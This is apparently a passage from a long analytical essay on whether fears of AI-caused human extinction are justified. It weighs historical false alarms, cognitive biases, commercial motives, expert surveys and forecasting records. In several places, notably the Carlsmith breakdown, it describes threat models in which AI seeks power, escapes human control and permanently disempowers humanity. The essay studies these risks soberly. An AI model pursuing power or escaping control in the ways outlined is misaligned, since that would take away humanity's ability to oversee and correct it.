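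This defence is easy to abuse, since anyone can claim credit for a disaster that didn't happen. Pinker accuses the programmers who fixed the Y2K bug of claiming such credit and compares them to a salesman of elephant repellent. The bug arose because old software stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Organisations spent about $100 billion on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Pinker's best evidence is that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no trouble either. The US Senate's final report nevertheless found that government and industry had averted a crisis, although they may have overspent by 30%. Pinker is right to look at those who did nothing, because they come closest to showing what would have happened without the repairs, but they may have used software that others had already fixed.

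The ozone case is much stronger. Scientists knew how the gases destroyed ozone and had measured the damage before governments acted. Anyone who defends AI warnings by claiming that a disaster was averted needs the same kind of evidence.

### Selective lists

Nobody seems to have counted how often predictions of technological doom fail. The forum post *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* reports that its author asked several people in AI safety for a dataset of such predictions and found none. The argument therefore relies on lists of failed predictions that critics have compiled to make a point, and these lists leave out any predictions that came true.

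Astral Codex Ten makes this objection in reply to someone who argued that people once feared coffee, so AI will be fine too. It lists dangers that people feared too little, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. The false alarms would be informative only if we knew they were more common than neglected dangers. The blog applies the same standard to an argument from its own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is no more evidence that superintelligence is possible than the coffee story is evidence that AI is safe.

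Critics also lengthen their lists with fears that were not about the end of civilisation, such as Victorian doctors' worry that railway travel caused insanity. Lewis includes a pundit's 2019 warning of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19 appeared within months and, by Lewis's figure, killed 7 million in three years. The pundit's number was too high, but a government that had listened would have been better prepared.

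### Survivorship and near misses

Even a complete list of past predictions of doom would include no correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, applied this reasoning to natural disasters. However often they sterilised planets, observers would always find themselves on a planet that had escaped. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, concluded that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that leave no observers.

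Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had different evidence. Suppose a forager has eaten one mushroom a day from the same patch for twenty days. If each mushroom had a one in six chance of killing him, he would have had less than a 3% chance of surviving this long. He could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to think that the mushrooms are safer than that. Thomas accepts that, among worlds that survive, the true rate of potentially fatal events tends to be higher than the observed rate. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

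If Thomas is right, humanity's survival counts against high estimates of risk, but the record is short. If technology had a 50% chance of ending humanity in each decade since 1945, the chance of surviving eight decades would be about 0.4%, so survival all but rules out a risk that high. With a risk of 1% per decade, the chance of surviving would be 92%, and with a risk of 0.1% it would be 99%. Survival barely helps to choose between these two, though one risk is ten times the other. Survival so far also doesn't test the danger from a superintelligence, because humanity has never lived alongside one.

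Near misses add information that a count of disasters leaves out. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Someone who looks only at outcomes would record 1983 as another safe year. Petrov's decision suggests that the danger was greater than the absence of war implies. It is hard to say how much greater, because his superiors might also have recognised the error.

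### The choice of reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that people use to judge how likely a new case is. Critics put AI catastrophe in the class of predicted technological apocalypses, none of which has happened. Someone else could choose the class of species that encountered a much more capable species, where disaster is common. Humans hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction, and gorillas now survive largely because people choose to protect them.

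The comparison with other species also has weaknesses. People design AI and decide how to train it, whereas moas had no such role in making humans. Some species, such as dogs and rats, have flourished alongside people. But predicted apocalypses are a mixed group too, including both a forecast of famine and a theory about soot. Neither class resembles AI closely enough to settle the matter. The choice between them depends on which features of AI matter most, such as whether its makers can control its goals, which is itself in dispute.

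### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose a critic's list did contain ten comparable predictions, all of which failed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no catastrophes in ten trials, the chance that the eleventh prediction comes true is 1/12, or about 8%.

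The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if every rate of catastrophe from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. If the rate is *p*, the chance of ten failed predictions in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so ten failures count heavily against high rates but barely against low ones. The average of *p*, weighted by this chance, is the integral of *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰ divided by the integral of (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 1/132 divided by 1/11, or 1/12.

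Few people would board an aircraft that had a one in twelve chance of crashing. The result is also close to the 10% that Anna, in the earlier example, reached by reading the arguments about AI. A critic who applied Laplace's rule would therefore get a P(doom) that many people would call alarmist.

However, the 8% estimate is unsound because the rule assumes a chance of 1/2 before any trials, which is far too high for a prediction that the world will end. Someone who started at 1%, and held that view as firmly as if they had seen one catastrophe in a hundred earlier cases, would lower their estimate only to 1/110, or 0.9%, after ten failed predictions. Most of the difference between 8% and 0.9% comes from the starting assumption, which nothing in the record could justify.

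The answer also depends on how many failed predictions the critic counts, since three would give 20% and a hundred would give about 1%. Laplace's rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of disaster, but there is no reason to think that this chance is the same for overpopulation and AI. Some of the trials also have not taken place, since nobody has fought the nuclear war that would test the prediction of nuclear winter.

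### How predictions of doom spread

The historical record is more informative about how such beliefs spread. In the common pattern Landau-Taylor describes, intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then sketch how this could happen within a decade or two, usually with careful qualifications. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the qualifications, and the public believes it for twenty or thirty years before losing interest. He sees the same pattern beginning with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. After readers read its title as a firm prediction, its authors added a notice that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032.

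If Landau-Taylor is right, the popularity of a forecast is weak evidence for it, and readers should be especially wary of predicted dates. The planners who relied on fifty casualties per ton show that officials can also repeat a number long after forgetting its basis. But Landau-Taylor adds that people usually abandon these fears out of boredom, not because anyone has refuted the argument. If so, a loss of interest is also weak evidence of safety. Public fear of nuclear war, for example, has faded since the 1980s, but thousands of warheads remain.

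Physicists had a better method than listing earlier scares when people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, might destroy the planet. According to Tegmark and Bostrom, the fears prompted a detailed technical report on three ways this could happen, including the creation of a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists could not have determined from earlier scares whether a black hole would form, and no one can determine from them whether a superintelligent system would pursue the goals its makers intended.

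## Psychological and social causes of catastrophic belief

Landau-Taylor attributes the long series of technological scares partly to a public appetite for stories of doom. Psychologists have found several habits of mind that could contribute to this appetite by leading people to overestimate certain dangers, as well as habits that lead people to underestimate danger.

### Habits of mind that inflate fear

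People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a study in which people thought that accidents caused as many deaths as disease, although disease caused about sixteen times as many. Other researchers then tallied reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely followed the newspapers' selective coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match.

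Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the best-known pessimists about AI, but he warns that fiction can distort judgements about it. He complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were historical cases. Davies and Roy-Stang add in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025) that people tend to believe claims they hear repeatedly. Frequent headlines about extinction could therefore persuade readers even if the evidence behind them was poor.

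Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes an experiment that shows one form of this bias, in which the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting accounts of a danger, one from government and one from industry. People treated the more alarming account as more informative, whichever source it came from. Someone who hears one AI researcher predict extinction and another dismiss it may respond the same way.

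Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked some people to imagine a chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock in an experiment, and others to imagine a chance of losing $20. According to Sunstein, the median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

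The amount people offered to pay to avoid the shock barely depended on its probability. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should, based on expected value, pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one. These people offered about $7. Hope had a similar effect. People preferred an unemotional prize to an emotional one when the prize was certain, but preferred the emotional prize when the chance of winning was low.

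Sunstein tested a more realistic danger by asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". When the risk was ten times higher, the average offer was 173% higher among students who read the plain description and 81% higher among those who read the gruesome one. The difference was in the direction Sunstein expected, but it was not statistically significant. Makani et al. (2024) list several later experiments in which people made worse decisions when the outcomes were emotional, including one that asked Swiss students about side effects of medicines, such as memory loss.

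In the shock and arsenic experiments, the experimenters told people the probability, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe. The results suggest that a frightened public might demand the same laws whether the chance of catastrophe was 10% or 0.01%, but they do not explain why a researcher who has thought about the probability estimates it at 10%.

### Habits of mind that deflate fear

Normalcy bias is the tendency to expect life to go on as usual despite signs that it won't. Davies and Roy-Stang note that people are often slow to act even on disaster warnings and evacuation orders, and suggest that people may underestimate how much AI will change their lives. Yudkowsky gives the example of people who live on flood plains and refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. They tend to treat the floods they have recently experienced as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees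 make floods rarer, but people then take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage rises. The availability heuristic can also make people underestimate the risk of human extinction, since nobody can remember such an event.

Other people's calm can also keep someone from recognizing a danger. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room while people sat inside. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, someone reported the smoke only 38% of the time. When one person sat with two of the experimenters' accomplices, who ignored the smoke on purpose, that person reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky suspects that people take cues from one another in the same way when they hear of an existential risk.

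Optimism bias is the tendency to expect unrealistically good outcomes. In one study, psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they had expected and a week longer than their worst-case predictions. An AI company that wants to finish its safety tests before a rival releases a product could similarly underestimate how long the tests will take. Davies and Roy-Stang also cite evidence that people overestimate their control over events, especially under stress and competition, and AI developers often work under both.

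Scope neglect is a failure to respond to the size of a harm. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the stated death rate from chlorinated drinking water only quadrupled what people would pay to avoid the risk. These results support Anders's claim that feeling does not grow in proportion to the size of a disaster. But the studies measured how much people care, and someone who cares too little about extinction may still overestimate its probability.

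### The net direction of error

A list of biases does not show whether people fear AI too much or too little. Davies and Roy-Stang started from existing lists, picked the biases that seemed relevant to AI, and dropped some for which they found weak evidence or no meaningful example. Researchers have named more than 200 biases, so critics and defenders of AI warnings could each draw up a long list that suited their side.

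Biases differ in strength, so counting those on each side would not show whether people overestimate or underestimate the danger. Suppose that two biases each raise a person's estimate of the odds of catastrophe by half, and a third cuts it to a quarter of its value. Together they multiply the estimate by 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.56, so the person underestimates the danger even though two of the three biases inflate it.

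Many biases can also work in either direction. Sunstein points out that people who neglect probability may treat a small risk as zero. In one study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, although the risk adds up over a lifetime of driving. Overconfidence is a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain, whether they call an AI catastrophe inevitable or impossible. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer to a factual question, the right answer fell outside the range about 43% of the time.

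Feelings about a technology similarly affect how people judge its risks. When researchers told people about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, people rated its risks lower, even though they had learned nothing new about the risks. People may therefore underestimate the dangers of AI if they are enthusiastic about it and exaggerate them if they dislike it. Yudkowsky recalls that he once expected greater benefits from AI than from biotechnology or nanotechnology, and that AI gave him "not the least anxiety". He became worried only after working through the problems in much greater detail.

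Different people may also make opposite errors. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, observes that biases can affect both the analyst who issues a warning and the policymaker who receives it. If a researcher exaggerates a danger and a minister ignores all such warnings, their errors do not produce a sensible policy.

The experiments were about birds, shocks and student theses, and people may judge AI differently. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed yet. Davies and Roy-Stang propose such experiments, including one that would show people headlines putting the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 and compare their attitudes.

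Yudkowsky warns that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will seem to fit some psychological error. Pessimists can cite this warning when critics attribute their views to bias, but optimists can do the same.

### Selection and agreement among researchers

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger. Suppose that 1,000 people read the arguments and give an average P(doom) of 3%, and that the 50 most worried become AI safety researchers. The average in the new field might be 20%, even if all 1,000 weighed the arguments honestly. A survey of the field would then greatly overstate how worried a typical informed reader is. Selection can also work the other way, since people who expect AI to kill everyone have a reason not to build it. A survey of AI developers could therefore understate the worry, although some people join AI companies hoping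 to make the technology safer.

People tend to adopt the opinions of groups they belong to. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that someone whose peers see AI as a threat to humanity may accept that view uncritically, while someone with optimistic peers may play down the risks. They cite research on retirement planning and insurance in which people were more likely to follow their peers when a larger majority had made the same choice. Warning people about herd influence did not reduce the effect.

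Agreement of this kind is weak evidence, both among Ben's friends and among a hundred engineers who each assume that someone else has checked whether a system is safe.

Some critics suspect that fear of AI comes from personality. A forum essay, *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, likens extreme fears of AI to symptoms of several psychiatric disorders, but it presents no measurements of the people it describes. A proper test would measure people's anxiety or pessimism before they encountered the arguments about AI risk, then compare the scores of those who came to fear an AI catastrophe with those of equally well-informed people who did not. Even a strong correlation would not show whether anxious people were overestimating the danger or calm people were underestimating it.

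### Media coverage and moral panic

Alarming stories attract audiences, which gives news organisations a reason to run them. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), complains that journalists rarely ask where the alarming claims come from. He writes that a BBC *Newsnight* presenter could respond only with "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton told the programme in September 2026 that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%.

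A taste for drama can exaggerate hopes as well as fears. The media also report company leaders' promises that AI will cure cancer or bring an "age of abundance". *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* records both promises.

Sociologists use the term "moral panic" for public outrage that far exceeds the harm that provokes it. In Stanley Cohen's classic account, the media exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn the people they hold responsible, experts propose remedies, and the authorities adopt measures that often outlast the panic. Adam Thierer uses "technopanic" for moral panics about technology. Alarm over teenagers sending each other sexual text messages, for example, distracted people from more serious problems of privacy and consent.

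*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* describes the fear of AI as an inverted moral panic, in which the heads and chief scientists of AI companies raise the alarm about an imaginary, humanlike version of their own software. In a typical moral panic, authorities turn the public against a marginalised group.

Calling the fear of AI catastrophe a moral panic assumes that the danger is small, which is the point in dispute. Sociologists who study a crime panic can compare the outrage with the number of crimes, but they have no comparable figure for a catastrophe that has not happened. The label is easier to justify for fears that researchers can already check. For example, the same paper cites research on AI companions that found people's initial fears about social isolation were often exaggerated.

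### The parallel with religious apocalypse

In a 2008 article on "Apocalyptic AI", Robert Geraci compared the hopes of AI enthusiasts with early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Those believers expected God to end history, create a new world and resurrect people in glorified bodies. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who wrote popular books about the future of AI, looked forward to a paradise in which human minds would live on in machines. In Geraci's comparison, evolution takes the role of God by guaranteeing that the new world will come.

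Thelot, citing Geraci, extends the parallel to fears of AI and divides the typical apocalyptic story into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people suffer because they lose their jobs, and researchers rescue humanity by solving alignment.

Geraci's parallel fits the hopes for AI better than the fears. Moravec and Kurzweil promised paradise, whereas the paper clip scenario ends with everyone dead. Thelot's stages are also broad enough to fit warnings that were sound. Ozone depletion was a real danger, yet its story includes a polluted atmosphere, a warning from scientists, growing damage, a threat to life on Earth, a rescue by treaty and a slow recovery.

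Thelot's examples of a rescue include scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. Yudkowsky also uses an asteroid to argue that literary criticism cannot measure a risk. He writes that a reviewer may fairly call a novel about an asteroid strike apocalyptic, but estimating the chance of a real strike takes astronomy and the historical record.

The religious parallel may still help explain why stories about AI are so appealing, and why some people are more certain of them than the arguments justify. A believer who took both good and bad news about AI as signs of the end would fail the test for bias. Determining whether many people think this way requires evidence about the people themselves, beyond the resemblance between religious stories and stories about AI.

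### The charge of commercial motive

In autumn 2026 several writers accused AI companies of promoting doom to sell their products. The debate came after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next decade above 10%.

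O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years, I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype about AI and help the industry attract investment. Ball accuses the industry of imposing this story on the public by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people cannot understand. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* adds that costly safety rules could benefit the largest companies by keeping out smaller competitors.

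Fear of AI is older than the money to be made from it, which suggests that the wish to sell AI did not create the fear. Yudkowsky drafted his chapter on biases in 2006, sixteen years before ChatGPT, while working at a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, when chatbots were not yet a large business. Ball himself points out that such warnings are not new.

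The commercial explanation also predicts that people with no AI product to sell should be less worried, but some of the most prominent are very worried. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Bengio made his career in academic research. Academics can gain attention and funding from warnings, but they do not need to sell chatbots to do so. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns against building the technology at all, so it is hard to read as advertising.

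Former employees are a harder case. Coxon gave up his job, which is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right. AI companies employ thousands of people, and a few might resign in alarm even if the danger were small. Ball also disputes the assumption that the people who make a technology must know best how it will affect the world.

Ball responds to the evidence of sincerity by arguing that the technology companies now seem to believe their own myth. This may be true, but it changes the accusation, because people who believe their own warnings are not inventing them to make a sale. The belief could have spread through the industry by selection and agreement among colleagues, without any plan to deceive.

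Small non-profits had been issuing warnings about AI for years before the heads of famous companies repeated them to a much larger audience. A commercial motive therefore cannot explain where the fear came from, though it may help explain how far it has spread.

Companies can also profit from reassurance and optimism. A company that wants customers to trust its product and governments to leave it alone has a reason to call the product safe, as tobacco companies did for decades. Davies and Roy-Stang note that people may come to believe a company's repeated claims about safety testing, whether or not they are true. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Doing so would also increase Nvidia's sales. Anyone who rejects a warning because the speaker has a commercial motive would have to reject Huang's claim for the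 same reason.

A company's warning or reassurance fails the test for bias, and deserves no weight, if the company would have issued it whatever the facts. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more attention. When a company delays a profitable product because it failed a safety test, the delay is usually better evidence of danger than anything its chief executive says in an interview.

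## Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

Informed people disagree enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in which forecasters and experts estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven people answered zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%. Most of these estimates must be far from the truth, and perhaps nobody knows enough to give a useful one.

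### Surveys and tournaments

The best-known survey of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. The organisers asked 1,321 of them for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"; *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the full question. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

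In the 2022 tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, debated for months, but the two groups' estimates remained almost as far apart as at the start. In 2023 the Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. They examined each other's arguments for eight weeks, and again their estimates hardly changed.

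| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
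| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 40–60% |

The researchers' 5% and the AI experts' 3% may reflect much the same opinion, because the 5% is for a broader outcome. It includes permanent disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive, and has no deadline, whereas the 3% is only for extinction by 2100.

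Who is surveyed makes a bigger difference. The Harvard audience answered almost the same question as the researchers, yet its median was about ten times theirs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes this partly to self-selection, since people worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event. The organisers had also added a remark about AI progress being "unimpeded", and AI had improved in the two years between the surveys.

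Forecasters with good records also disagree. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, estimated in 2022 that misaligned AI had a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. That is more than sixty times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Samotsvety's question also covered outcomes short of extinction, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

In the 2023 exchange, the two groups disagreed more about this century than about the distant future. When the Institute asked about the next 1,000 years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%. Many sceptics seem to have thought that dangerous AI would take a long time to arrive, or that people would have time to deal with it.

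Newer studies mostly cover researchers' views on related questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This does not show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone might want to slow down because of a 1% risk or job losses. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds researchers divided over whether AI could improve itself so fast that it far surpassed human abilities. The interviewers chose participants to get a variety of opinions, so the study cannot show how common each opinion is.

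### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Some of the people who give these probabilities put little trust in them. Hinton has estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, but he added that such numbers are "all just gut feelings", according to *Are we creating alien beings?*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not rely on such figures at all:

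- Past cases can supply a probability only if there is a suitable reference class, and AI catastrophe has none.
- A theory can supply one only if people have tested it, and no tested theory covers AI catastrophe.
- Personal judgement deserves trust only if someone can score it, and nobody can score forecasts of extinction.
- These probabilities should therefore not inform policy.

Car insurers can estimate risk from a reference class of millions of past drivers, and astronomers can use a tested theory to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable reference class or theory, and even the data they have may mislead them. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on deaths from AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe current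 AI rather than the future systems that people fear.

Forecasts of extinction are difficult to score, partly because no one would survive to score a correct one, and partly because ordinary scoring rules give very little weight to errors about small probabilities. A common rule, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event has a true probability *q* and a forecaster gives *p*, the error adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected penalty. Someone who says 60% about a fair coin adds 0.01. Someone who says 1% when the true risk is 0.1% adds only 0.000081, less than a hundredth as much, even though the forecast is ten times too high. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent score on everyday questions and still be very wrong about rare disasters.

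Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but people can check who has predicted AI progress accurately and give their opinions more weight. The weak point of this argument is the assumption that people who predict AI progress well also judge extinction risk well. When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament, it found no clear relation between accuracy and concern about long-term risk.

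It is similarly uncertain how well AI systems can forecast an AI catastrophe, which is far from an ordinary forecasting question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on less ordinary ones.

Another reply is that governments cannot avoid judging how likely a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments do not worry much about alien invasions. That is sensible because an invasion seems extremely unlikely. A government that treated AI catastrophe the same way would be assuming that it was about as unlikely, even if the government never wrote down a number.

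Their argument is a strong one against precise estimates. The evidence could not justify a law that would make sense at a 3% risk but not at 2%. However, the argument applies equally to low estimates, so it doesn't show whether the danger is large or small. Anyone who accepts it has to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38% as well as Samotsvety's 25%.

### Chains of steps and separate routes

One way to make an estimate less arbitrary is to divide a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though each step is likely.

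When a story is vivid, people often judge that two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the first question covered a break for any reason, including an invasion. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the story more convincing.

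The 2023 survey of researchers shows the same pattern. The median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI, but 10% for extinction or disempowerment because people could not control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual was inconsistent, but the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. Mentioning a cause probably made catastrophe easier to imagine. Detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* may have the same effect on their readers.

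The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did the multiplication explicitly in a 2021 report, whose argument Carlsmith later presented in a talk. He estimated the chance that, by 2070:

- people could build AI that plans and understands its situation well enough to gain power (65%);
- they would have strong incentives to build it (80%);
- making it safe would be much harder than making it attractive to use (40%);
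- some of these systems would seek power in ways that caused enormous damage (65%);
- the problem would grow until humanity lost power permanently (40%);
- this would be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Dividing a story into steps can also make the estimate too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. At 50% each, his chance of getting through all six was about 2%, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that people are reluctant to give a probability of 98% or 99%, even to a step that is almost certain. If nobody is willing to go above 80%, the estimate falls to about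 11% with ten steps and 1% with twenty, so a sceptic could get almost any figure by adding steps.

People may also forget to revise the probabilities of later steps on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Trump's chance of surviving the last stages was much higher once he had survived the first few, since that showed he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. Similarly, if AI systems had already caused enormous damage by seeking power, safety measures would have failed badly, so the chance that they would keep failing might be well above 40%.

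Finally, a chain of steps describes only one way for a catastrophe to happen, so refuting it does not rule out the others. Suppose that AI could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, by helping a terrorist make a pathogen or by provoking a war between great powers, and that each has a 10% chance. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. It would be 30% if no two could happen together, and 10% if they could only happen together.

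Another dispute is about how to combine uncertain estimates. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The paper was entered in a contest whose organisers considered 7% to 35% plausible. Bates argues that averages mislead when people's uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

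That can be true even if the overall probability is much higher. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 40%. The risk is then probably no more than 1%, but there is a one in three chance of living in the dangerous world, where it is 40%. The overall chance of catastrophe is the average of the three figures, about 14%. Bates's picture is useful because it shows how much the estimate depends on whether the dangerous world is a serious possibility, but it gives no reason to leave that world out of the total.

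### How well people have forecast AI progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of capability forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

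Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI had found. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel for forecasting AI's progress and effects. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI systems reached 94% by September of that year.

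The forecasts erred in both directions. *AI 2027* overestimated the overall pace of progress, as AI had advanced 70% to 90% as quickly as the scenario described. But even *AI 2027* underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

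A forecaster can be wrong about AI capabilities without being wrong about the risk of catastrophe. The chance of an AI catastrophe is roughly the chance that sufficiently powerful AI will exist, multiplied by the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. For example, two sceptics might both estimate the risk by 2050 at 1%. The first gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving by then and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The second thinks it will almost certainly arrive by then but gives it only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If rapid progress convinces the first sceptic that superintelligence is almost certain by 2050, that sceptic should raise the estimate to about 20%. The second has no reason to change, having already expected superintelligence by then.

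Todd's findings therefore matter most to people who doubt the danger because they expect slow progress. The findings also weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates based on their track record, since that record is poor on AI. For people who think powerful AI would be safe, fast progress matters mainly because it could leave engineers less time to find and fix faults.

### El Louadi and the evidence of 2026

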